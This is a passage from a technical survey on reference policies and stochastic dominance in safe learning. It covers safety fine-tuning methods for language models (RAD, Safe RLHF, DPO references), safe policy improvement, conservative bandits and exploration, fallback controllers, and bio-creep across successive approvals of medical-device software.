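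Melnyk and colleagues compare the probabilities that two models give to a fixed set of answers, whereas RAD scores answers that the models write themselves. A model can strongly favour the better answer in every recorded pair and still write harmful answers of its own. However, Melnyk and colleagues penalise quantiles where the learner falls short, and RAD does not.

### Why the margin does not ensure dominance

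First-order dominance on cost requires $B=0$, but RAD's constraint contains only $A$. A learner can therefore satisfy the constraint without even lowering its average cost. For example, if it lowers the cost by 30 points at half of the quantiles and raises it by 30 at the other half, $A$ and $B$ are both 15 and the average cost is unchanged.

Subtracting one quantity from the other leaves the difference in average cost:

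$$A-B=\mathbb{E}[C_{\text{ref}}]-\mathbb{E}[C_\pi].$$

This identity allows a direct comparison with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that limits the learner's average cost and has no dominance constraint. Chittepu and colleagues found that the SFT model's average cost was about zero, so they set the Safe RLHF limit at −10 to match RAD's margin. Any policy that meets this limit has $A-B\ge10$ and hence $A\ge10$, so it also satisfies RAD's unweighted constraint. RAD's constraint is therefore the looser of the two unless the reverse gaps vanish.

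The paper reports that the reverse gaps typically shrink towards zero as training converges. If they do, $A\ge10$ guarantees an average cost at least 10 points below the reference's. A designer could build in this guarantee by adding an upper limit on $B$, with a tolerance for sampling error.

RAD also allows designers to weight the quantiles. If $w(q)$ is the weight at quantile $q$, the weighted versions of $A$ and $B$ differ by the change in a weighted average of costs:

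$$A_w-B_w=\int_0^1 w(q)\big[Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q)\big]dq.$$

Economists call this weighted average a spectral risk measure when the weights never fall as costs rise. Equal weights give the ordinary average, and putting all the weight on the top tenth gives the average cost of the worst 10% of answers. The weighted constraint also leaves out $B_w$, so its guarantee has the same gap.

### Results against the SFT model and against Safe RLHF

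Chittepu and colleagues trained seven variants of RAD with different weights, three times each, and tested them on BeaverTails questions held back from training. They used the cost model to determine which answers were safe. In the table, a positive difference means the RAD variant had the lower cost. The weighted column uses each variant's own weights.

| Method | Quantiles with most weight | Safe answers | Difference from SFT | Difference from Safe RLHF | Weighted difference from Safe RLHF |
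|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD, uniform | All equal | 92% | +147.1 | +7.9 | +7.9 |
| RAD, single quantile | Around the 90th percentile | 88% | +73.1 | −66.1 | −3.0 |
| RAD, worst tenth | Top 10% of costs | 97% | +126.8 | −12.5 | +56.6 |
| RAD, linear | Rising steadily | 94% | +131.2 | −7.3 | −0.5 |
| RAD, power | Rising faster | 96% | +135.9 | −3.5 | +9.5 |
| RAD, exponential | Rising faster | 96% | +147.9 | +8.2 | +22.2 |
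| RAD, Wang | High costs | 96% | +144.6 | +5.7 | +27.9 |
| Safe RLHF | None | 93% | +138.5 | – | – |

Only 55% of the SFT model's answers were safe, so a learner that just matched this reference would give a harmful answer to nearly half of these questions, which are more provocative than ordinary ones. If answers are judged only as safe or unsafe, all eight trained models dominate the SFT model on these measured rates. Five of the seven RAD variants also had a higher safe rate than Safe RLHF.

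Best-of-$n$ sampling from the SFT model might have done about as well as RAD. If each SFT answer had a 45% chance of being unsafe, choosing the safest of four would give a safe answer 96% of the time. This is an upper limit because some questions are harder than others. The selection might also favour unhelpful refusals. Chittepu and colleagues compared RAD only with the SFT model and Safe RLHF, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement needed training.

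The paper calls its cost comparisons "dominance differences", but the unweighted ones are differences in average cost, $A-B$, multiplied by a constant, so a positive value does not show that a model dominates the reference. All eight are positive against the SFT model, including the one for Safe RLHF, so a positive value also does not show that a dominance constraint produced the improvement.

Chittepu and colleagues did not normalise the weights in these comparisons, so a difference of 147 cannot be read as nearly 15 times the margin of 10, and figures for different weightings cannot be compared with each other. The signs of the differences and the ratios within a single weighting are still meaningful. Safe RLHF reduced average cost by about 94% as much as the RAD variant with the largest reduction.

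The unweighted differences between the variants and Safe RLHF have mixed signs. Four variants had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, and a policy with a higher average cost cannot dominate in either order. The result was clearest for the variant that emphasised the worst tenth of answers, with a difference of −12.5 and a standard deviation of 2.8 across the three runs. This variant had the most safe answers, but it would have failed if the Safe RLHF model had been the reference. For most of the others, the variation between runs was at least as large as the difference.

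Its weighted difference was +56.6, so it reduced the costs that its weights emphasised. A designer who cares most about the worst answers could reasonably prefer it to Safe RLHF. But this advantage came from the weights, and a direct limit on the average cost of the worst tenth might have achieved it without a reference policy.

Although safety improved, the reward model scored answers from the single-quantile, worst-tenth and linear variants as less helpful overall than Safe RLHF's. The other four variants did about as well as Safe RLHF. Safe RLHF also trained an extra network to predict future reward, and RAD did not, so the constraint may not explain every difference in their results.

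### An independent judge

Chittepu and colleagues used the same cost model to train the RAD variants and to count their safe answers, so a variant could have improved its score by exploiting the model's errors. To check this, they used HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers that was not used in training. They asked another language model, GPT-4o-mini, which of two answers to each prompt was less harmful. The table leaves out ties.

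| Method | Beat SFT | Lost to SFT | Beat Safe RLHF | Lost to Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD, uniform | 67.1% | 25.1% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, single quantile | 76.6% | 12.7% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| RAD, worst tenth | 72.9% | 11.4% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| RAD, linear | 75.3% | 12.4% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| RAD, power | 71.0% | 14.1% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| RAD, exponential | 74.7% | 12.7% | 28.0% | 19.9% |
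| RAD, Wang | 67.3% | 19.3% | 24.7% | 25.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 68.1% | 11.5% | – | – |

Every trained model beat the SFT model on at least two-thirds of the prompts, so the improvement was not just an artefact of the cost model. Five RAD variants also beat Safe RLHF more often than they lost to it. The power and exponential variants had the largest advantages, at 8 to 10 percentage points. The uniform variant, whose constraint is closest to plain first-order dominance, lost to Safe RLHF slightly more often than it won.

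The two tests ranked the variants differently. The single-quantile variant had the lowest safe rate on BeaverTails but beat the SFT model most often on HarmBench, while the uniform variant had one of the largest reductions in average cost but lost to the SFT model most often. Results varied considerably between training runs, so some of the difference in rankings may be due to chance. Another possible explanation is that a model can dominate the SFT reference on one set of questions but not on another.

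Win rates don't test dominance in either direction. A model can win 70% of comparisons because it is slightly less harmful on most prompts, and still be far more harmful on a few. Testing dominance on HarmBench would require the judge to score how harmful each answer is, so that testers could compare the two models' score distributions.

### A cloned policy as the reference

The robotics counterpart of supervised fine-tuning is cloning a policy from demonstrations, which engineers then improve. Farajzadeh and colleagues used such a clone as the reference for stochastically dominant preference optimization. With the first ranker, this method and self-play each paired 100% of their samples with worse ones from the clone. With the second, the method paired 98.8% and self-play paired 41.0%.

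The method draws a set of outputs from the reference and goes through the rankers in random order. For each ranker, it moves probability to that ranker's favourite output from the outputs that every ranking places below it. It then trains the policy towards the resulting probabilities. With a single ranker, the favourite receives all the probability, so the training target is best-of-$n$, which the method extends to people who disagree.

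How much the learned policy can improve on the reference depends on how far the rankers agree. If two rankers rank the outputs in exactly opposite orders, the only policy that dominates the reference for both is the reference itself. The starting policy is always attainable as a reference, but in this case the learned policy cannot improve on it.

A score of 98.8% is less impressive than it looks, because a policy that had learned nothing would score around 92%. Two sets of 100 samples from the same policy would allow about 92 such pairs on average. The dominance method scored above 92% for both rankers, while self-play scored well below it for ranker 2.

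The average rewards show the same pattern. The dominance method improved on the clone by 0.62 standard deviations for ranker 1 and 0.44 for ranker 2. Self-play gained 1.80 for ranker 1 but lost 0.22 for ranker 2, so it cannot have first- or second-order dominance over the clone for ranker 2.

Farajzadeh and colleagues also trained a policy on a weighted mix of the rankers' true rewards. It gained 0.84 standard deviations for ranker 1 but matched only 79.0% of its samples, fewer than an exact copy of the clone would. They observed that this policy had collapsed onto one kind of route, so its results probably varied little. If so, it would beat most of the clone's routes but never equal the best fifth. Such a policy fails first-order dominance for ranker 1 only in the upper quantiles, and would probably satisfy second-order dominance.

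### Changing the model in the distance penalty

A weak reference can slow learning in direct preference optimization, a common alternative to reinforcement learning. The method trains on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred, and compares how strongly the learner and the reference favour the preferred one. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, point out a problem they call premature satisfaction, in which the training signal fades once the learner does better than the reference, even if the learner still favours the wrong answer.

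In their example, the log probability of the preferred answer is 3 below that of the rejected one under the reference, and 1 below under the learner. The learner still gives the rejected answer a higher probability, but the weight on this pair has fallen from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.12. A better reference helps only partly, since even the strongest of the three they examined gave the rejected answer a higher probability in about 45% of pairs. Yuan and colleagues instead set the reference's margin to zero whenever it is negative, which raises the weight in the example to 0.73. This improved benchmark results by an average of 41% over the original method.

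Other experiments from 2025 and 2026 replaced the model in the distance penalty and mostly found that a newer or better one helps. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, trained a model once, then trained again from the original start with the first result as the reference, which raised win rates by about 2.5 percentage points. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, used a moving average of the learner's own parameters, and accuracy on questions that required a search engine rose from 31.2% to 34.8%. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that periodically resetting the reference to a recent version of the learner restored stability and allowed further gains. In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026), performance dropped substantially without resets and the penalty, but the experiment removed both together. By contrast, Wu and Echarghaoui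 (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, tried seven reference models and found that the choice among six of them mattered little. These experiments measured averages, accuracies and win rates, and the reference in a distance penalty limits how far the learner moves without setting a minimum for its outcomes. A newer model might improve training by loosening that limit, even if it would be a poor standard for the worst answers. To settle the dominance question, experimenters would have to keep the penalty fixed, change only the policy whose outcomes the learner has to match, and compare the resulting distributions.

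## Experiments that take an existing controller as the baseline

Most experiments on improving an existing controller compare expected returns, not whole distributions. By that standard, the learner with outcomes 4, 6 and 8 improves on the safe controller, which always earns 5. If the experiment compared whole distributions, the learner would fail because its worst outcome, 4, is below 5. That comparison would also need more runs to measure rare outcomes.

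Researchers in this field call the reference policy the baseline. It might be a company's current website, a rule for restocking a warehouse or an earlier learned policy.

### Changing the baseline only where the data suffice

Safe policy improvement starts from a log of the baseline at work. The learner has to find a better policy from the log alone, without trying anything out. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of a policy and $\pi_b$ is the baseline, the usual requirement is

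$$\Pr\big(J(\pi)\ge J(\pi_b)-\zeta\big)\ge 1-\delta,$$

where $\zeta$ is a tolerance. The probability refers to the log, so an unlucky log may still lead to a worse policy, but with probability at most $\delta$.

Most baselines take some actions very rarely, so their logs contain little data on those actions. If a rare action happened to go well the one time the baseline tried it, ordinary training will overestimate its value and produce a policy that always chooses it. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) avoids this by counting how often each action appears in the log in each state. Where the count is below a threshold, the method (SPIBB) copies the baseline's probability for that action, and it optimises freely over the remaining actions.

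In one example, the baseline chooses among four actions with probabilities of 10%, 40%, 30% and 20%, and the actions have estimated values of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The log contains too few cases of the first and last actions, so SPIBB leaves them at 10% and 20%, even though the last has the highest estimated value. It moves the second action's 40% to the third, for a total of 70%. A variant of the method can also lower the probability of rare actions, so it drops the first action and gives the third 80%. This variant has no proof of safety, but it was safer than the original in most of the experiments.

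For the original method, Laroche and colleagues prove that the requirement holds with

$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\log\frac{2|X||A|2^{|X|}}{\delta}}-\big[\hat J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi_b)\big].$$

Here $N$ is the count threshold, $V_{\max}$ the largest possible return, $\gamma$ the discount factor, and $|X|$ and $|A|$ the numbers of states and actions. The bracketed term is the improvement that a model fitted to the log predicts. For a problem with 25 states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.95, a threshold of 20 and $\delta$ of 5%, the square-root term is about 128, although no return in that problem exceeds 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would require a threshold of about 33 million. The theorem gives no useful guarantee at realistic thresholds, so the case for the method's safety depends on experiments.

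### Weak and strong baselines

The 25-state problem is a five-by-five grid in which the learner has to reach the opposite corner, and each move has a 25% chance of going in a direction the learner did not choose. The baseline's expected return was 0.4 and the best possible was 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 logs, trained policies on each, and reported the average result over all runs and over the worst 1%. A run means training on one log, so the worst runs are those in which an unlucky log produced a policy with a poor average return, not the worst trips across the grid under a single policy.

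Ordinary training beat the baseline on average but fairly often produced catastrophic policies, sometimes from large logs. A method that subtracts a penalty from the value of rare actions had one of the best averages, but its worst runs fell below the baseline when logs were small. The SPIBB variant stayed above the baseline in the worst 1% of runs. The original SPIBB did too, except with a low threshold and logs of ten journeys.

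To vary the strength of the baseline, Laroche and colleagues generated random problems with 50 states and set the baseline's expected return at

$$J(\pi_b)=\eta J^*+(1-\eta)J_{\text{random}},$$

where $J^*$ is the best possible expected return, $J_{\text{random}}$ is that of random actions, and $\eta$ runs from 0.1 to 0.9. The room for improvement is $J^*-J(\pi_b)=(1-\eta)(J^*-J_{\text{random}})$. It shrinks from 90% of the gap between random and optimal behaviour with the weakest baseline to 10% with the strongest.

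At $\eta=0.1$, caution was unnecessary because ordinary training and the penalty method had the best averages and were also the safest. SPIBB gained less from small logs because it kept copying a bad policy. At $\eta=0.9$, ordinary training still had a good average, but only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1% of runs, and the SPIBB variant became slightly unsafe when the threshold was too low.

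The paper scores results so that the baseline gets 0 and the optimal policy gets 1, which makes losses against different baselines hard to compare. At $\eta=0.9$, a policy that scores −0.5 is still 85% of the way from random to optimal, but at $\eta=0.1$, a policy with the same score would do much worse than random.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the threshold with a limit on the total amount by which the learner may change the baseline's probabilities in each state. Changes to rarely recorded actions count more toward this limit. Their weight is inversely proportional to the square root of the action's count, so the learner can change the probability of an action seen 100 times by five times as much as that of one seen four times. In similar random problems, the average over the worst 0.1% of runs fell slightly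 below the baseline only at $\eta=0.9$ with fewer than 20 recorded journeys.

### When only the log survives

Companies often have records of what doctors, operators or an old system did, but no copy of the policy itself. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate it from the log. In small problems they use the share of times the log shows each action in each state, and in larger ones they train a neural network to predict the action. They prove that the tolerance grows by

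$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3|X||A|+4\log(1/\delta')}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded runs, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward for a single step, and $\delta'$ controls the added risk of failure. Only more runs reduce this term. Longer runs do not, because everything in a run depends on how it began. Simão and colleagues point out that some such term has to exist, since otherwise a developer could take an empty log, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and expect to match that policy.

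They tested the method on a simulated helicopter that has to leave a square area as close as possible to one corner without going too fast. Each flight earned between −1 and 10 points, and the baseline, a partly trained network, averaged 2.27. The table gives results over 1,000 logs of each size. A transition is one recorded step, and the clone is a neural network's estimate of the baseline. The 1% quantiles describe the average scores of trained policies, not those of single flights.

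| Policy | Average, 3,000 transitions | 1% quantile | Beat the baseline | Average, 10,000 transitions | 1% quantile | Beat the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone alone | 1.47 | 0.75 | 0.2% | 1.88 | 1.34 | 3.2% |
| SPIBB, true baseline | 2.85 | 1.90 | 92.8% | 3.34 | 2.39 | 99.2% |
| SPIBB, clone | 2.29 | 1.43 | 58.2% | 2.97 | 2.15 | 97.3% |
| Soft version, true baseline | 2.99 | 2.31 | 99.0% | 3.54 | 2.82 | 100% |
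| Soft version, clone | 2.48 | 1.71 | 76.0% | 3.30 | 2.47 | 99.6% |
| Penalty on rare actions | 0.37 | −0.99 | 0.6% | 3.16 | 0.23 | 87.6% |
| Ordinary training | −0.77 | −1.00 | 0.1% | 0.25 | −1.00 | 7.6% |

With the larger logs, the penalty method had a higher average than SPIBB with a cloned baseline, 3.16 against 2.97, but its 1% quantile was about 2 points lower. Replacing the original baseline with a clone lowered SPIBB's average by 0.56 points with small logs and 0.37 with large ones. But in the random 50-state problems, an estimated baseline gave slightly better averages than the true one.

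The clone is useful for training but would be a poor reference for a dominance test. With 3,000 transitions it averaged 1.47, so a learner could dominate it and still do much worse than the controller that produced the log. The returns recorded in the log are a better reference because they come from the original controller and so contain no copying errors, although they are subject to sampling error.

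These figures do not rule out more crashes. A policy that scores −1 in 61% of flights and 10 in the rest averages about 3.3, the same as SPIBB with the larger logs. Nothing suggests that the trained policies behaved this way, but ruling it out would require the distribution of scores over single flights, which Simão and colleagues did not publish.

More recent work still compares expected returns but adds other techniques. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) aims to need less logged data by using known relations between a system's unknown probabilities. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines safe policy improvement with a shield, which blocks actions that are too risky.

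*SNPL* (2025) comes closest to a dominance test because it handles several requirements at once. It accepts a candidate policy only if the lower confidence bounds on all the required changes, corrected for the search over many candidates, are above zero. If no candidate qualifies, it returns the baseline. If the baseline has only a few outcome levels, a method of this kind could check first-order dominance level by level. It would need a tolerance for any level that the baseline always reaches, because no policy can reach that level more often than the baseline does.

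### A budget for experiments

A learner that can experiment on the live system doesn't depend on what the log happens to contain, but its early attempts may be costly. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to try new versions of its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time. They model this as a bandit problem, in which the learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and observes only the reward of the option it chose. If the current website has an average reward of $\mu_0$ and the learner's choice in round $s$ has an average of $r_s$, the constraint is

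$$\frac{r_1+r_2+\dots+r_t}{t}\ge(1-\alpha)\mu_0\qquad\text{after every round }t,$$

with $\alpha=0.1$ for this company.

Each round with the current website adds $\alpha\mu_0$ to a budget, which the algorithm can use to try options that may turn out worse. It first finds the option with the highest plausible average, then makes a pessimistic estimate of what the budget would be after trying it. If the estimate is negative, the algorithm uses the current website for another round.

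Regret is the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. Over $n$ rounds with $K$ alternatives, Wu and colleagues prove that with high probability it is at most of order

$$\sqrt{nKL}+\frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0},$$

where $L$ grows only logarithmically with $n$. The constraint is responsible for the second term. The table shows how that term changes with the permitted loss and the baseline's value when there are four alternatives.

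| Baseline's average reward $\mu_0$ | Permitted loss $\alpha$ | Saved per baseline round | Rounds needed to save 10 units | Extra term, as a multiple of $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10% | 0.050 | 200 | 80 |
| 0.50 | 5% | 0.025 | 400 | 160 |
| 0.50 | 1% | 0.005 | 2,000 | 800 |
| 0.25 | 10% | 0.025 | 400 | 160 |
| 0.25 | 1% | 0.0025 | 4,000 | 1,600 |

Halving either the permitted loss or the baseline's reward doubles the extra term. A low-reward baseline slows experiments because the budget builds up slowly while the noise that the learner must average out stays the same size. Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid the extra term in the worst case, apart from the logarithmic factor. A simpler strategy, which saves the whole budget before trying anything, does much worse because it multiplies the main term by roughly $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, which is 20 when $\alpha=0.1$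 and $\mu_0=0.5$.

The loss also depends on how much better the best option is than the baseline. If they are nearly equal, rounds that use the baseline lose almost nothing. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) assumes that the baseline is not optimal. If it were, the paper's condition for trying another policy would almost never be met.

This constraint is much weaker than dominance over the baseline. With a permitted loss of 10%, a learner that earns 0.5 in each of nine rounds can earn nothing in the tenth. If the website always earned 0.5, that one round would violate dominance in both orders. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires the expected reward in every round to be at least $1-\alpha$ times the baseline's, so the learner can't use earlier rewards to make up for a bad round. The actual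 reward can still be lower by chance.

### When actions have lasting effects

In a bandit problem, a bad choice affects only one round, but a robot that takes a wrong turn is still in the wrong place at the next step. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) extends the constraint to problems like the robot's, where choices affect later steps. It compares the expected reward of the sequence of policies used so far with that of the baseline. Garcelon and colleagues first considered using the rewards the learner actually receives, but even an optimal policy can fail that test through bad luck. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) does constrain received rewards, but only for bandits.

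Regret still grows with the square root of time, as it does without the constraint. However, the learner may have to run the baseline for a number of steps that grows at the same rate, whereas in bandits that number hardly grows. The proof also assumes that every policy eventually visits every state, so no mistake is permanent, which is a strong assumption for driving or medical treatment.

One experiment tested the method on a store that holds up to six items and faces random demand. The baseline was a hand-set restocking rule that earned 0.565 per step, compared with 0.603 for the best policy. The constrained learner never violated the constraint in 100 simulations of 70,000 steps. An unconstrained learner found good policies sooner but often violated the constraint in the first 15,000 steps, especially when the permitted loss was small.

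Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, apply the constraint to every run separately, so good runs can't pay for bad ones. Their algorithm mixes the baseline with a more adventurous policy and shifts towards the latter as its estimates improve. If the baseline's expected return is $\Delta_0$ below the optimum and the permitted loss is $\kappa$, the extra regret is proportional to

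$$\frac{\Delta_0}{\kappa^2},\qquad\text{compared with}\qquad \frac{\Delta_0}{\kappa(\kappa+\Delta_0)}$$

when the constraint applies only to the running total. For a baseline 0.2 below the optimum, cutting the permitted loss from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the first expression from 20 to 80 and the second from 6.7 to 16.

Li and colleagues motivate the stricter version with a robot that must not damage itself while learning to walk. But their constraint limits the expected return of each run, so it cannot guarantee that the robot avoids damage. If the baseline always gets a return of 5 and the permitted loss is 0.5, a policy that gets 5 in nine runs out of ten and 0 in the tenth still passes.

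### The case for and against a hand-built controller

Engineers can read a hand-built rule and explain why it acts as it does, and the rule stays the same from year to year. It can also be a strong reference, since the restocking rule achieved 94% of the best possible return. But few tasks are as well understood as that restocking problem, where engineers already knew from theory that the best policy is a threshold rule and only had to choose the numbers.

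A fixed controller's performance can vary with its operating conditions. Laroche and colleagues ran the same helicopter baseline in simulators with different amounts of random disturbance. It did much better in calm conditions, which made it harder to improve on. Engineers therefore need to run the controller and the learner under the same conditions, since old records of the controller's performance may set the wrong standard.

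Caution can also make a controller useless. In the five-by-five grid, one method chose the policy with the best worst-case return over all models consistent with the log. The resulting policies stayed in the middle of the grid, where the log had the most data, and did not head for the goal. Only the goal gave a reward, so a policy that never reaches it has a return of zero. Every policy dominates such a reference, so a dominance constraint based on it would exclude no policies.

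An existing controller may not provide a reference outside the conditions it was designed for. For example, a rule that brakes when the gap to the car ahead is too small does not specify how to respond to a cyclist approaching from the side. Engineers can exclude such situations from the comparison, but dominance then guarantees nothing about them. If they apply the rule anyway, the learned policy only has to dominate a controller that does not respond to cyclists.

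Many safe controllers have nearly constant outcomes, which makes them lopsided references. Suppose a controller's returns are normally distributed with mean 5 and standard deviation 0.1, and a learner's are normally distributed with mean 6 and standard deviation 1.

| Quantile | Controller | Learner | Learner's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.8 | 3.7 | −1.1 |
| 10% | 4.9 | 4.7 | −0.2 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
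| 90% | 5.1 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 5.2 | 8.3 | 3.1 |

The learner's returns are lower than the controller's at the lowest 13% of quantiles. With the same spread, the learner would need an average of about 7.1 to match the controller at the 1% quantile and about 8.4 to match it at the 0.01% quantile. At the 99% quantile, the learner's return could drop by 3 points and still match the controller's. Reducing the learner's spread would help more than raising its average. If the controller's returns did not vary, the requirement would be that the learner's return never falls below the controller's.

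A hand-built controller is therefore a good reference for the worst outcomes, within the conditions its designers had in mind. It does little to protect typical performance, so anyone who cares about that needs a second reference or an objective that rewards it.

### Why a fallback does not guarantee dominance

Many systems keep the controller as a backup and switch to it when the learner gets into trouble. Such a system can still do worse than the controller's record, which comes from runs that the controller handled from the start. Garcelon and colleagues warn that a learner can reach states from which even the baseline cannot recover good performance.

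Suppose a controller drives at 20 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared when an obstacle is 50 metres away. It needs 40 metres to stop, so it never hits a stationary obstacle. A learner drives at 30 metres per second and hands over to the controller 50 metres from the obstacle. The car needs 90 metres to stop from that speed, so it hits the obstacle at 20 metres per second. The system detected the obstacle and the controller braked as designed, but the outcome is worse than any the controller would have produced on its own.

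To guarantee a return of at least $c$, the system has to hand over while the controller can still deliver it. Let $R_t$ be the return collected so far and $m(s)$ the least that the controller can earn from state $s$ onwards. Before each of the learner's actions, the system must check that

$$R_{t+1}+m(s_{t+1})\ge c$$

in every state the action could lead to, and hand over for good if the check fails. If the condition also holds at the start, no run earns less than $c$. The combined policy then dominates a controller that always earns exactly $c$.

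If the controller's returns vary, a floor on the learned policy's returns is not enough to ensure dominance. A policy that always earned 4.9 would match the worst outcome of a controller with returns of 4.9, 5 and 5.1, but it would fail both first- and second-order dominance because its average is lower.

The check also depends on knowing $m(s)$ in states that the controller would never have reached on its own. Engineers can sometimes calculate $m(s)$ for a simple hand-built rule, as with the braking distances here, but rarely for a neural network. In the braking example, the learner would have to hand over control at least 90 metres from the obstacle, so the car would need longer-range sensors than the controller alone requires.

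## Updating a deployed system: the original or the latest version as the reference

Once developers deploy a learned policy, the next version has to improve on it. They can compare each new version with the first release or with the version currently in use. The two comparisons can give very different results after a long series of updates.

### How a series of passes can end in a loss

Suppose every update first-order dominates the version before it. If $Q_0$ is the original's quantile function and $Q_n$ is that of the $n$th update, then

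$$Q_n(q)\ge Q_{n-1}(q)\ge\dots\ge Q_0(q)\quad\text{for every } q,$$

so the latest version also dominates the original. The proof for second-order dominance is the same, with expected shortfalls in place of quantiles and the inequalities reversed. A series of exact improvements therefore cannot end below its starting point, provided that every comparison uses the same measure of outcomes and the same population.

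A tolerance breaks this argument. If each update may fall short of its predecessor by $\tau$ at any quantile, the chain guarantees only

$$Q_n(q)\ge Q_0(q)-n\tau.$$

If developers compare each update with the latest version and allow a loss of 0.01 each time, twenty updates can lose 0.2 in total. With the same tolerance on accuracy, a classifier that starts at 90% could end at 70% without failing a comparison. If the developers compared every update with the original instead, the total loss could not exceed 0.01.

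Medical statisticians call this gradual decline bio-creep. They first described it in series of drug trials, where each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last one that passed.

When a system is judged on several measures, its quality can decline even if every update improves one of them. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) calls an update acceptable if it worsens no measure by more than a set tolerance and improves at least one. Suppose the tolerance is 5 percentage points. One update loses 2.5 points on the first measure and gains 1.25 on the second, and the next does the reverse. Both updates are acceptable, but together they lower both measures by 1.25 points. After eight updates that alternate this way, both measures are 5 points lower. Two versions can also be acceptable replacements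 for each other, so a manufacturer could switch back and forth between them and get approval each time.

Testing error can cause a decline even without a tolerance. A test at the 5% level passes about one in 20 updates that fall just short of the standard. If a developer proposes 20 such updates and tests each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

The population can also change between comparisons. Suppose a diagnostic program serves younger and older patients, and each diagnosis is either right or wrong, so dominance depends only on the success rate. The share of younger patients falls from 90% in the first year to half in the second.

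| Version | Right for younger patients | Right for older patients | All patients, year 1 | All patients, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 60% | 78% | 70% |
| Second | 85% | 40% | 80.5% | 62.5% |
| Third | 70% | 60% | 69% | 65% |

The second version dominates the first on patients from year 1, and the third dominates the second on patients from year 2. Yet the third version is worse than the first for younger patients and no better for older ones. Both comparisons are exact, but transitivity does not apply because they use different populations.

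Finally, an update can improve everything that developers measure and make something else worse. The measured outcomes then improve along the whole chain of versions, so developers can't detect the loss by choosing a different earlier version as the reference.

### Simulated updates to a medical device

Feng and colleagues studied how a regulator could let a manufacturer update diagnostic software without reviewing every change. They simulated programs that decide whether a patient has a disease, and measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients a program detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. The tolerance was 5 percentage points on each. If a diagnosis is either right or wrong, these two rates determine the whole outcome distribution among sick patients and among healthy ones.

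The simulations compared six approval rules. Under one, the regulator approves every update, and under another, the regulator approves none. Two rules test each update at the 5% level, one against the original version and the other against the current version. The remaining two control the rate of bad approvals. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved before it, so the definition includes bio-creep.

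Feng and colleagues call one of these two procedures BAC, for "bad approval count". An update has to pass a test against every approved version, from oldest to newest, and testing stops at the first failure. BAC sets the levels of its tests to keep within an error budget, which limits the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 periods to at most 0.2. If a manufacturer proposes one update per period and BAC spreads the budget evenly, each proposal gets a level of about 1%, which is stricter than the 5% of the simple rules.

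The other procedure, BABR ("bad approval and benchmark ratios"), permits more bad approvals when the manufacturer makes real progress. It keeps a benchmark, which changes only when an approved version proves superior to the old benchmark with no tolerance. Each new benchmark in the window raises the permitted number of bad approvals by 0.2. Counting benchmarks instead of approvals prevents a manufacturer from raising this limit by alternating between two versions.

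Two simulations used sequences of proposals designed to provoke bad approvals. The first ran for 200 periods, and each proposal lost half the tolerance on one measure and gained a quarter of it on the other, as in the example above. The second ran for 100 periods, and proposals improved for 15 periods, then alternated between ten periods of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives averages over 50 runs, with bad approvals reported for the worst 15-period window.

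| Rule | Gradual decline: bad approvals | Gradual decline: final sensitivity | Rise and fall: bad approvals | Rise and fall: final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% |
| Compare with original | 0.06 | 77.9% | 6.30 | 74.9% |
| Compare with current | 1.18 | 71.5% | 0.02 | 80.1% |
| BAC | 0 | 77.8% | 0 | 79.9% |
| BABR | 0 | 77.7% | 0 | 79.9% |
| Approve everything | – | – | 15.00 | 71.1% |

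When the updates gradually got worse, bio-creep occurred consistently if the regulator compared each update with the current version. That rule approved about nine updates per run, and the final program's sensitivity was 7 percentage points lower than the original's, with a similar drop in specificity. Comparing each update with the original kept the loss to about 1 point, because the original stayed the same.

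The results reversed when the quality of the proposed updates rose and then fell. The original was a weak program with a sensitivity of 69.7%, so after the early improvements nearly any later version could pass a comparison with it. The constraint had become slack and allowed regression, and the rule of comparing with the original approved about 42 updates, many of them worse than the versions they replaced. Comparing with the current version worked well because the declining proposals were worse on both measures and soon fell outside the tolerance.

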